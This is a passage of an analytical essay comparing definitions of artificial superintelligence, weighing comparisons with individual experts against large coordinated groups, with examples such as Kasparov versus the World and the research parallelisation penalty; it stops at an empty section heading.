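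Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, defines superintelligence by comparison with a group. In *Keep the Future Human*, "full" AGI means AI that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no individual can do. Aguirre illustrates this by imagining the ten most competent people you know of combined into one. Superintelligence goes further, far surpassing human capabilities in all domains and "outperforming collective human expertise".

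Aguirre gives no number of experts and no working time. The definition also allows the AI to outperform people in generality, quality, speed "and/or other measures", which weakens it considerably. Under a literal reading, an AI that produced the same results as the world's experts in half the time might qualify, although it would fail the DeepMind criterion, which requires both better and faster results. Aguirre first posted the essay in November 2023 and last revised it in March 2025, according to the publication record of *Keep the Future Human*. The revised version cites Amodei's country of geniuses and describes a similar minimum for superintelligence: many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well.

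### How the definitions compare

The table gives the lowest ordinary reading of each number, as before. "Open" means that the definition leaves the matter unspecified.

| Definition | People | Working time | People-years | Tools | Domains | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind criterion | 20,000 experts | 10 years | 200,000 | Those of 2010 | Virtually all | Reliably better, in about a tenth of the time |
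| (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI | 8 billion | 1 year | 8 billion | Open | Most, if the rule for t-AGI still applies | Better |
| Largest corporations (OpenAI, 2023) | Tens of thousands to 2 million | Open | Tens of thousands to 2 million per year | Those of 2023, by implication | Most | Above expert skill, equal in output |
| Level 5, "Organizations" (OpenAI, 2024) | Any organisation | Open | Unknown | Open | Open | Equal |
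| Country of geniuses (2024) | No human group; 2 million AI copies | Tasks of up to several weeks | 20 to 200 million per year, all done by AI | Open | Most relevant fields | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner |
| Collective human expertise (2025) | All experts, by implication | Open | Unknown | Open | All | Far better, in quality, speed or another respect |

Only the DeepMind criterion and Ngo's definition give both a number of people and a working time. Ngo's definition assumes 8 billion person-years of work and the DeepMind criterion 200,000, so Ngo's figure is 40,000 times as large. This ratio does not measure how much harder Ngo's standard is to meet, and Ngo's standard is not necessarily the harder one in every case.

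Suppose that breeding a better variety of a plant that flowers once a year takes ten generations. Twenty thousand experts have time to do it in ten years, but eight billion people can't do it in one year, because extra people don't make the plants flower sooner. In contrast, eight billion people could record every dialect in the world in days by each recording their own, while 20,000 linguists might still be travelling after ten years.

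Most research lies between these extremes, and the comparison then depends on how many people can usefully work on a problem at once. If a million can, Ngo's group does a million years of useful work, five times as much as the DeepMind group. If only 20,000 can, Ngo's group does a tenth as much as the DeepMind group. The two groups do equal work if the limit is 200,000 people. This calculation favours the larger group because it leaves out the parallelisation penalty, the output lost when more people share the same work.

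The tools each group can use could shift the comparison in the other direction. The DeepMind group is limited to 2010 technology, while Ngo sets no date, so his eight billion people could presumably use the AI systems available to them. His standard would then rise as those systems improve, while the DeepMind standard stays fixed.

If both groups have equal tools and coordinate well, which standard is higher depends largely on Ngo's claim that people can almost always split long projects into shorter parts. If the claim is true, and many of those parts can be done at the same time, all the world's experts would achieve more in one year than 20,000 of them would in ten. If many important problems have to be solved one step after another, the smaller group benefits from having more time, which no number of additional people can replace.

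## Definitions that compare AI with individuals, or not with humans at all

Definitions that compare AI with individuals are easier to test than those that compare it with large groups. An evaluator can invite the world's best chess player to a match against an AI, but nobody will hire 20,000 experts for ten years to see whether an AI can beat them, let alone eight billion people for one year.

### Better than every single person

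Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known scale of this kind in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They rate an AI system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how many tasks it does that well). The scale has five levels of performance above level 0, which is for systems without AI.

| Level | Performance | Examples at a single task |
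|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish |

A system that reaches level 5 across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, is an ASI. The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, so evaluators would compare an AI's English prose only with prose by literate adults fluent in English. This restriction makes no difference at level 5, because the best person among the skilled is also the best person overall. That is an advantage, since most other human baselines give different results for random adults and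 for specialists.

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and how many of them a system must pass. They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the scale for treating generality as either narrow or general, and propose five levels instead. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system's level as a floor with spikes of ability above it, so brilliance at mathematics cannot compensate for incompetence at planning. It leaves the definition of level 5 unchanged.

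An older definition comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports a survey of AI experts from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom described "high-level machine intelligence" as able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked how soon after that there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions", and reported the answers as estimates for superintelligence. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Among respondents from a list of the most cited AI researchers, the medians were 5% and 50%.

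The survey wording requires a bigger margin than level 5 but less breadth, because "most professions" is a much weaker condition than the "virtually all domains" in Bostrom's 2014 book. It also covers physical jobs such as plumbing, which Morris and colleagues leave out. Müller and Bostrom later regretted not explaining whether "most" refers to professions or to the people who work in them. Suppose an economy has ten professions, one of which employs 90% of workers. An AI that masters the other nine has mastered most professions, but not the work most people do.

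The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach various milestones, defines ASI as "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". This definition combines the survey's large margin with Bostrom's breadth. But testing it requires a unit for "much better", and a natural choice is the gap between the best professional in a field and a typical one.

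Chess ratings show how that would work. A player needs a rating of 2500 to become a grandmaster, and Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, which is 382 points higher. A program as far above Carlsen as he was above a grandmaster rated 2500 would be rated 3264 and could expect to score about 90% against him. Law and nursing have no comparable ratings, so the size of the gap in those fields would be a matter of judgement.

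### What a single person can and can't be compared with

The main advantage of these definitions is that evaluators can test them one task at a time. A test needs only the system and the best available people, and a clear defeat in one field is informative even if nobody has tested the others. By contrast, people can always dispute how well a hypothetical group of experts would have done.

Still, it is hard to establish that an AI beats everyone. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring an AI to match the highest human score in their sample, but note that it is difficult to put a margin of error on a maximum. On average, about one adult in a thousand would outperform the best person in a random sample of a thousand adults, which amounts to about five million people among five billion adults. Evaluators can avoid this problem by inviting known champions in fields such as chess or competitive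 programming, but not in fields such as middle management, where nobody knows who is best.

Aguilera Briones gives the best practical argument for judging AI by its performance. If a system does expert-quality work across a wide range of paid intellectual jobs, demanding further proof of generality looks like "metaphysics obstructing an obvious practical fact". The reply is that no AI has ever had to face a task its designers did not anticipate under such definitions. This isn't quite fair to Morris and colleagues, who want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks, though they have not built one.

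A more serious problem is that many important projects are too big for any individual. An AI that manages to design an airliner outperforms every person working alone, even if its airliner is much worse than those Boeing and Airbus already make. Morris and colleagues accept a version of this result when they say that a system with a skill no human has, such as communicating with animals, outperforms all humans by definition. That is sensible for communicating with animals, which no team of people can do either, but it is far too low a standard for designing airliners.

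Comparisons with individuals also leave open how many copies of an AI should compete against one person. Testing one copy at a time would keep the comparison fair, but it would show little about what the owner of a million copies could do. Genewein and colleagues avoid the question by using a large group as their baseline.

A defender of the individual standard could answer that a system better than everyone at everything, including management, would soon outperform large groups too, provided its owner could afford enough copies. This is plausible, but it means the individual standard describes an earlier stage than the DeepMind criterion does, so one can't simply replace the other.

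### Measuring how fast a system learns

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv propose giving up human-level yardsticks altogether and making "superhuman adaptable intelligence" the goal of AI research. A system with this intelligence can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. The authors would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

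Goldfeder and colleagues first argue that human intelligence isn't general. In their view, evolution made people good at what their survival required, such as walking and recognising objects, and people mistake this for generality because they can't perceive their own blind spots. By their argument, even Carlsen is not objectively good at chess, only much better than other humans, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better.

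Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, but neither matters much for defining ASI, because outperforming people in every field of human activity is equally demanding whether or not those fields are called "general".

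Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that breadth reduces performance. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method works best on every problem, and add that a system with finite energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows. They conclude that an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry will probably do each task worse than a specialist.

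The theorem is weaker support than it seems, because it gives equal weight to all possible problems, most of which have no pattern that any method could learn. The problems people care about have a lot in common. Careful reading, for example, helps in both law and medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, and can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. They also mention systems that send each request to a specialised part of the model. Such a system could be both broad and specialised, and the DeepMind criterion would allow this, since a single ASI can consist of many parts under that criterion. The argument from specialisation is therefore mostly about how to build a very capable AI.

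The objection to human baselines is stronger. Programs that improve by playing against themselves have surpassed people without imitating them, and a developer who aims only at human-level scores may neglect valuable tasks that no human can do. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that human performance is a useful reference early on, but they consider testing skills one by one hopeless because the number of possible skills is unlimited.

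However, measuring the speed of learning still requires most of the choices they hoped to avoid. Suppose one system learns to diagnose skin diseases in three days and then stops improving, while another needs three weeks and ends up far more accurate. Which one learned faster depends on how accurate a system must be to count as having learned the task, and the obvious standard is the accuracy of a good dermatologist. Their definition includes the phrase "exceed humans" without specifying whether this means individuals or groups. It also sets no deadline for learning a task, and they deliberately leave "utility" undefined, so someone else has to decide which non-human tasks matter.

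Another difficulty is that the measure Goldfeder and colleagues propose, as stated, is only speed and does not account for prior knowledge. A system that has already read every dermatology textbook may appear to learn the subject in an hour. François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which they call the closest to theirs, takes account of what a system already knows and how much experience it has had.

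Even so, the speed of learning matters for the expert-group criterion. People who work on one problem for ten years develop concepts that did not exist at the start, like those Byrnes came up with for his lidar. A system that knew everything in print but could learn nothing new would do well on many tests of individual skill but probably fail a ten-year research project.

### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

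A more basic objection is that there may be no single scale of intelligence, and so no point on one where superintelligence begins. Müller and Bostrom write that it is unclear whether intelligence can be measured, or even compared as "more" or "less", along a single dimension.

The usual evidence for a single dimension of intelligence comes from testing people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so psychologists can summarise much of the variation with one number, the general factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to this work. The correlation was found in human populations and may not hold for machines. The paper also cites Chollet's objection that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data, rather than intelligence.

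*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a definition by Attard-Frost, who treats intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance". On this view, a measurement of intelligence depends on the system, its surroundings and the people measuring it, so there is no neutral total amount of intelligence to find.

A single average score can hide large differences between an AI's abilities. Morris, Altman and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, with people on two tests. It scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics, roughly the top 3%, and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning, roughly the bottom 16%. The average of the two scores is 0.49 above, so a reader who saw only that figure might think the model was slightly better than the average person at both.

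Averages also depend on weights, so the choice of weights can decide which system counts as more intelligent. Suppose system A scores 99 for reasoning and 40 for memory, while B scores 60 and 90. With equal weights, B has the higher total, 150 to 139. If reasoning counts double, A has the higher total, 238 to 210.

The best reply is that a criterion about output needs no total. Müller and Bostrom drew this conclusion themselves, and asked their respondents about performance in professions. The reasoning is easy to make exact. Let $a_i$ be the AI's score in domain $i$, $b_i$ the score of the human baseline, and $w_i$ the weight of that domain. If $a_i > b_i$ in every domain, then

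$$\sum_i w_i a_i > \sum_i w_i b_i$$

for all weights, as long as none is negative and at least one is positive. People who disagree completely about what matters most would still agree that the AI is ahead.

This reply fully works only for a system that leads in every domain. "Virtually all domains" allows exceptions, and with exceptions the weights matter again. An AI that leads by one point in 99 domains and trails by 20 points in the last is ahead if all domains count equally, but behind if the last counts ten times as much as each of the others. Quality within a domain can also have several dimensions. For example, one vaccine may be safer and another more effective. Regulators routinely choose between such options, so this difficulty is no reason to abandon the criterion. The objection is a bigger problem for the Legg-Hutter score, which adds up performance across all environments using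 fixed weights.

A system far above the human range would also be hard to describe with current measures of unevenness. Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest capping each score, for example at three standard deviations from the human average, so that extreme values don't dominate. They admit that the cap is somewhat arbitrary. With that cap, a system at 5 standard deviations in law and 50 in mathematics would score 3 in both and appear perfectly even.

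### One imagined system under each definition

A hypothetical AI is exactly as good as the best human in every field. It exists as a single copy and works at human speed, which is slow for a machine. It has a robot body for jobs that need one.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Level 4, Exceptional AGI | It equals the best person in each field but doesn't outperform them |
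| Müller and Bostrom | High-level machine intelligence, but not superintelligence | It doesn't greatly surpass everyone in most professions |
| AI Futures Project | Not ASI | It is no better than the best humans |
| Ngo | 1-year AGI, but not (1 year, 1)-AGI | It beats most experts but only ties with the best |
| DeepMind criterion | Above AGI, but not ASI | It does one expert-year of work in a year, against the group's 200,000 |
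| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Unknown | The description leaves out how fast it learns |
| Intelligence as several quantities | No verdict | It has a profile of abilities and no total |

The imagined system is almost exactly what Aguirre calls full AGI in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, from Keep the Future Human. It also falls in the gap between AGI and ASI that Genewein and colleagues leave unnamed.

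The first verdict in the table could change depending on which tasks the benchmark includes. Drafting a Japanese patent for a new drug requires expertise in law, chemistry and Japanese, and nobody is the world's best at all three, so the imagined system would beat every individual at that task. If a benchmark consisted mostly of such mixed tasks, the same AI would move from level 4 to level 5 and count as an ASI. It would gain no such advantage over the DeepMind group, which could include a patent lawyer, a chemist and a translator.

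Speed matters too. At a tenth of human speed, the system could still write the best legal opinion in the world, but it would be too slow to work as an emergency doctor. Making a million copies would not change the result under definitions that compare AI with individuals, as long as evaluators tested one copy at a time. It could change the result under the DeepMind criterion if the copies divided the work well enough to finish in a year what takes the experts ten.

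## Whether the output of a large group amounts to superintelligence

A million AI copies that divide their work well might outproduce any group of people, even if no copy is more capable than one person. Some writers think human groups that divide their work well have been superintelligent for thousands of years, in which case the expert-group criterion only requires more of something that already exists. Others think no number of ordinary minds adds up to a superintelligence, so the criterion would include systems that aren't superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues think a large enough collection of fast, human-level AIs would be superintelligent.

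### Corporations, cultures and grain accounts

The economist Glen Weyl said in a November 2025 talk that superintelligence is "already all around us". According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, Weyl counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligence because they have capabilities that people lack on their own. One example is Kaizen, a system of continuous improvement in Japanese factories after the Second World War. Nobody could teach every line worker everything about making a car, so managers had to guess which information about the wider process mattered most. Workers who had that information found ways to improve their own step.

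Kaizen is a good example of how a group can know more than any of its members. But Weyl uses "intelligence" in an unusual sense, which depends less on whether a system completes a task the way a person would than on whether it monitors its own functioning and responds to new information by its own logic. A corporation does this, and so does a human body when it keeps its temperature at 37°C. The expert-group criterion is about results, such as designing a bridge, so a religion could be superintelligent in Weyl's sense without meeting it.

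In the Science essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that human intelligence is already collective, which makes it unclear what "human scale" means. They attribute earlier leaps in intelligence to social organisation rather than better brains. Language, they say, let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and conclude that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

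That conclusion doesn't follow from the scribe's ignorance, because most people don't understand how they digest food, and their digestion is not more intelligent than they are. A better reason for it is that the accounts helped to feed a city, which no scribe could have managed alone.

Evans and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two AI models that reason in writing before they answer, produce something like a debate, in which their reasoning is questioned and corrected from several points of view. Strengthening this conversational style showed that it accounts for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. The style also emerges in training that rewards only correct answers. Because a single model produces the whole debate, these findings are evidence for the value of argument but not of having many participants. They do suggest that one mind is hard to distinguish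 from many, which is why Genewein and colleagues chose a large group as their baseline.

The network scientist Petter Holme, in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, replies that groups can also make people stupider. He mentions academic science, where extra investment brings diminishing returns. He raises the possibility that collective intelligence and collective stupidity now cancel out, in which case AI agents trained on human knowledge would get stuck roughly where people are. Diminishing returns don't prove this, because researchers may have solved the easy problems first. Holme is more convincing when he advises against analogies with human society in general, because future AI agents need not work together the way people do.

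AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects several experiments on small groups. Groups did better than individuals in most of them, but not on every task. Shaw (1932) found that groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. Group members caught many of each other's mistakes, but neither groups nor individuals solved the last two problems. Thorndike (1938) found that groups were better at solving crosswords but not at making them. Taylor and Faust (1952) found that groups of four did no better than pairs at twenty questions.

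Part of a group's advantage requires no cooperation. If each person has a one-in-five chance of solving a puzzle, at least one of four people working separately will solve it 59% of the time. These experiments are too small to show what 20,000 experts can do, but they suggest that it is much easier for a group to beat a typical individual than to solve problems no individual can.

If Weyl and Evans are right, the DeepMind criterion describes a difference of degree. Humanity as a whole, with the tools of 2026, may already outperform 20,000 experts with the tools of 2010 on many problems. But no existing corporation meets the criterion. The comparison group could have recruited the corporation's own staff, so the corporation's only advantage is newer technology, and only in its own line of business. One can therefore call corporations superintelligent, as Weyl does, and still want a separate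 word for a system that would outperform all of them.

### Work that a group can't divide

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky argues that corporations are superhuman only at work they can divide. Boeing's best airliner is far better than any that a single Boeing engineer could design. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go match in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee.

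A simple model shows why extra people help so little with such work. Suppose each person in a group proposes one plan, the quality of the plans is normally distributed, and the group always picks the best. With ten people, the chosen plan is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. With a thousand people it is 3.2 better, and with 20,000 it is 4.0 better, so the last 19,000 people add less than one standard deviation.

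Real groups do worse than this, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and don't always recognise the best one. In 2016, expert commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol might be a mistake. It was one of the strongest moves of the match, but a committee of professionals would probably have voted it down.

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to beginners, argues that corporations can't think faster than people, so no company could write an operating system in one minute, however many programmers it hired. It also argues that ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity "would probably fail where Einstein succeeded".

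The claim about physicists is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and the history of physics doesn't settle it. Einstein relied on his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, to find the geometry he needed for general relativity. Quantum mechanics took about 25 years and the work of a dozen or more physicists. These cases show that exceptional people benefit from working together, but they don't show that a group can succeed without such people.

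### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played against everyone on the internet who wanted to vote on the opposing side's moves. More than 5,000 people voted on a typical move, and about 50,000 took part in total. The sides took turns, with one move every 24 hours. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, nevertheless considers the game a triumph of collaboration. None of the World Team's contributors was as strong as Kasparov, and many voters were very weak players (on one turn, 2.4% of voters chose an illegal move). Yet Kasparov often couldn't tell who was winning, and said the game didn't turn decisively in his favor until after move 51.

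Nielsen gives much of the credit to Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old who was one of the team's four official advisers. Krush read the public forum, corresponded with stronger players and published a tree of possible moves with the best replies to each, so that people didn't waste time on lines that others had already refuted. From move 10 to move 50, the World Team always played the move she recommended. The former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten the voters in an earlier game, in which they were much less coordinated.

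Some of Nielsen's readers doubt that the crowd mattered much. One estimates that Kasparov's rating was 300 to 400 points above Krush's, but only about 150 above Alexander Khalifman's, a grandmaster who sent her ideas. A player 150 points weaker can still expect to score about 30%. A day per move also removes much of Kasparov's advantage, because anyone can look up openings and try out moves on a real board. The same reader would bet on three good grandmasters thinking together against Kasparov. Nielsen answers that many people made small contributions and some made significant ones, all of which went through Krush.

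Both could be right, since a few strong players may have supplied most of the ideas while the forum caught their errors. But relying on one trusted person also hurt the team. According to later computer analysis of the ending, the World Team could have drawn until its 54th move, when it followed Krush's recommendation and lost, although the other three advisers had suggested moves that would have kept the draw.

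The game is good evidence that an organised team can play better than its members, even at a task as hard to divide as chess. It is weak evidence that groups can't match a genius, because Kasparov was also reading the World Team's discussions. It doesn't test the DeepMind criterion, because a group recruited from the entire human population would have included Kasparov.

### Whether human-level copies are enough

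If the group can rely on its best member, the criterion is much harder to pass than Yudkowsky's objection to corporations would suggest. He has a demanding standard of his own, which Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls instrumental efficiency. A system meets it if no person can find a better way to achieve the system's goals than the one it chooses. For example, a grandmaster who sees a modern chess program make a strange move should assume the move is good. Corporations fall far short of this standard. Outsiders often see a company's mistake years before the company corrects it, and no corporation can be relied on to build the best nuclear plant that people could imagine.

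A system that passes the DeepMind criterion must come close to Yudkowsky's standard. If one person could see a better plan than the system's, a well-coordinated group would include that person, follow the plan and beat the system. The system would therefore have to choose plans that people can't improve on, at least with the technology of 2010.

The critics can still object that many copies of a human-level AI might meet the definition without any copy thinking more deeply than a person does. Genewein and colleagues accept this possibility and don't see it as a problem. They imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, and find it hard to argue that this would not be the step from AGI to ASI. Such a collective could also avoid some weaknesses of human organisations. For example, an AI chief executive could talk to every employee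 directly, so the company would need fewer layers of management.

The report defines AGI as the level of the median person, but the group in its criterion for ASI can include the best person in every field. A million median chess players could write more beginners' lessons than any grandmaster, but they would still lose to Magnus Carlsen. Copies of a median-level AI could therefore transform the economy and still fail the report's criterion. To pass in virtually all domains, the copies would need to match the best humans wherever the work can't be divided. The report predicts that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, which would narrow this gap but not close it.

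They also leave open which kinds of problems groups can solve just by adding members. Human groups benefit from dividing work and from having members who know different things. Today's AI collectives benefit mostly from dividing work, because their members are such similar copies. It is unclear how much copies of the same model can gain from one another when only their instructions differ.

One reader of AISafety.info thinks that clever enough organisation could make many ordinary minds behave like a greater one. This is true in principle, since people could carry out a chess program with pencil and paper and together play better than any grandmaster without understanding why. But if a move takes a trillion elementary operations, and each of 20,000 people does one every ten seconds, the group needs about sixteen years per move. More importantly, somebody has to write the program first. An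 organisation can therefore be far more capable than its members, but the example doesn't show that ordinary members could work out how to organise themselves that way.

### The abstraction barrier

The view that human-level copies are enough for superintelligence is hardest to defend when it comes to inventing new concepts. Genewein and colleagues discuss the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner that AI systems that learn mainly from human writing may be unable to go beyond the concepts in it. People formed ideas such as force by observing and experimenting with the world, whereas current models receive those ideas ready-made. In Lerchner's view, computation can't discover fundamental new concepts without an agent that has experiences and connects symbols to physical reality.

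The report illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. According to the report, it is highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

They are probably right about the model, but no person at that time could have done it either. Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687 and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. Physicists needed those 228 years partly to build instruments and make measurements that thinking could not replace. A fair comparison would be between what the model could have achieved and what 20,000 experts from before Newton's time could have achieved in ten years.

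Genewein and colleagues suggest that even if the barrier kept every individual AI at human level, a large collective of copies might still reach ASI. This would work if the copies lacked only time or memory. It is harder to believe if Lerchner's explanation is correct, because a million systems that can only recombine existing concepts would only recombine them faster. Giving the copies laboratories and robots might help, but physical experiments would then limit their speed, because a chemical reaction takes as long for an AI as for a person.

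How much this barrier matters for the criterion depends on what counts as a new concept. If only ideas as basic as force count, the barrier would affect a few areas of fundamental science, and a system could fail there and still succeed in virtually all domains. If the concepts that Steven Byrnes developed for an unusual lidar also count, most long research projects need new concepts, and a system limited by the barrier would do worse than the expert group in almost every domain where ten years of work makes a difference. This broader barrier now looks unlikely, at least in mathematics, where AI has produced original proofs, but the narrower one remains possible.

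### What Einstein's example could settle

Demis Hassabis proposes a more practical version of the thought experiment, in which an AI has to devise general relativity from what Einstein knew. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train the AI only on knowledge available up to 1911, four years before Einstein completed the theory. Hassabis calls this a test of AGI, but passing it would take far more ability than the AGI in his own company's report has, since the median person could not derive general relativity from any amount of reading. In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he says that AI must come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own, not just solve an equation or prove a conjecture.

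A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had realised in 1907 that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and in 1911 he published a prediction that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had already developed the geometry that general relativity needed. A model trained on this work would have most of the necessary ideas and would have to work out how they fit together. Success would be an extraordinary achievement, but sceptics could still say the model had only recombined existing ideas. An earlier cutoff, such as 1906, would weaken that objection.

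The test would be more informative about groups if researchers compared three systems: a single copy of a model about as capable as an average physicist, ten thousand copies of that model organised like a research field, and a single, stronger model that uses as much computing as all the copies together. The researchers would have to keep every later text out of the training data, because even one modern textbook would contain the answer.

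- If the ten thousand copies succeed and the single copy fails, organisation can produce deep ideas from ordinary minds. That would support Genewein and colleagues, and also Weyl and Evans, because the difference between existing groups and a superintelligence would look more like one of size and organisation.
- If only the stronger model succeeds, Yudkowsky and AISafety.info are right that some problems need a better mind and not more minds.
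- If all three fail, the abstraction barrier becomes more plausible, although a different training method might still overcome it.
- If the single copy succeeds, the barrier is much less plausible, but the result says little about groups.

Even if the copies clearly failed, that would not show that the DeepMind bar is too low. The expert group can include the Einsteins of its time, so the copies would lose to it on such problems, as the critics think they should. The critics would have a stronger case if the same copies beat the expert group at nearly everything else, including designing aircraft, developing drugs and writing software. The copies would then pass in virtually all domains and count as an ASI, even though they could not do what Einstein did.

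## How output grows with more people, more copies and more time

The experts in the DeepMind criterion are "well-coordinated", and how hard they are to beat depends heavily on what that means. In practice, 20,000 people get less than 20,000 times as much done as one person, and this shortfall is called the parallelisation penalty.

### The penalty in numbers

Economists who study research often describe the penalty with a short formula:

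$$E = N^{\lambda}$$

Here $N$ is the number of researchers, and $E$ is the number who would produce the same output if working together caused no losses. The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) usually lies between 0 and 1. Economists call it the "stepping on toes" parameter, as Clark (2026) explains in issue 475 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*. At $\lambda = 1$, doubling the number of researchers doubles output. At 0.75 it raises output by 68%, and at 0.5 by 41%.

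| $\lambda$ | What 20,000 experts are worth | Experts needed to match 20,000 who lose nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.75 | About 1,700 | About 540,000 |
| 0.5 | About 140 | 400 million |

If "well-coordinated" means that the experts lose no output by working together, the standard is about 12 times what a real organisation of the same size could achieve at $\lambda = 0.75$, and about 140 times at 0.5. It is hard to say which figure is closer to the truth. The exponent surely differs between fields, and a single value is unlikely to hold for every group size from five to 20,000.

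Even perfect coordination can't remove the whole penalty, because some steps can't begin until others are finished, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If 1% of a project must be done in sequence, 20,000 people can finish it at most 100 times as fast as one person. A sensible reading of the criterion is therefore that the experts waste no time on rivalry or duplicated work but still have to wait for each other's results. That puts the bar between what the real organisation would achieve and 20,000 times one person's output, and closer to the higher figure for work that splits easily.

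Under the formula, working ten times as long increases output more than having ten times as many people, because the exponent applies to the number of workers and not to the years. For example, 20,000 experts working for ten years achieve 1.8 times as much as 200,000 working for one year if $\lambda$ is 0.75, and 3.2 times as much if it is 0.5. Running AI copies ten times as fast has the same advantage over running ten times as many copies.

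### Evidence from human groups

Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system that took about 5,000 person-years in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In one of his examples, three people do a job that should take them four months. After two months they have finished only the first quarter, so nine person-months of work remain, which would take the three of them three more months.

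Suppose their manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. Only two people do useful work that month, which leaves seven person-months of work for a team of five. By this arithmetic, the team finishes about two and a half weeks earlier than the original three would have. But it also has to divide the work again, discard some of what it has done and test for longer, and Brooks expected this to cancel the gain.

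This is one manager's experience, not an experiment. The time spent training new people would also matter little to a group with ten years ahead of it. Communication, the other problem Brooks describes, matters more. Five people form 10 pairs who might need to talk, and 20,000 people form about 200 million. No organisation lets every pair talk, so large organisations need managers, departments and written rules, each of which loses some information.

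Large groups may also be worse at finding new directions. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They counted a paper as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the work it had built on. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the most cited 5% of papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5%. (This is the same Evans who argues that human intelligence is collective.)

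Nobody assigned these researchers to teams at random, and people with an odd idea may prefer to work alone. If team size does cause the difference, the DeepMind group should probably spend its first years as several thousand small teams, and only later put most of its people on the best approach. A real research field is fairly good at spreading people across small teams but much worse at moving them to the best approach, since few professors will drop their own project because a rival's looks better.

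Research can also slow down over time, whatever the size of the group. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) compared the rate of progress in several fields with the number of researchers. Genewein and colleagues cite that paper's estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

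An 18-fold fall in productivity per researcher over roughly forty years means that it halved about every ten years. If the DeepMind group slowed down at the same rate, its ten years would produce as much as about seven years at the initial pace. That loss is small compared with the parallelisation penalty, and part of it may be the same penalty. At $\lambda = 0.75$, 18 times as many researchers supply only about nine times the effective effort, so crowding alone would explain one of the roughly four halvings.

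### When more AI agents help

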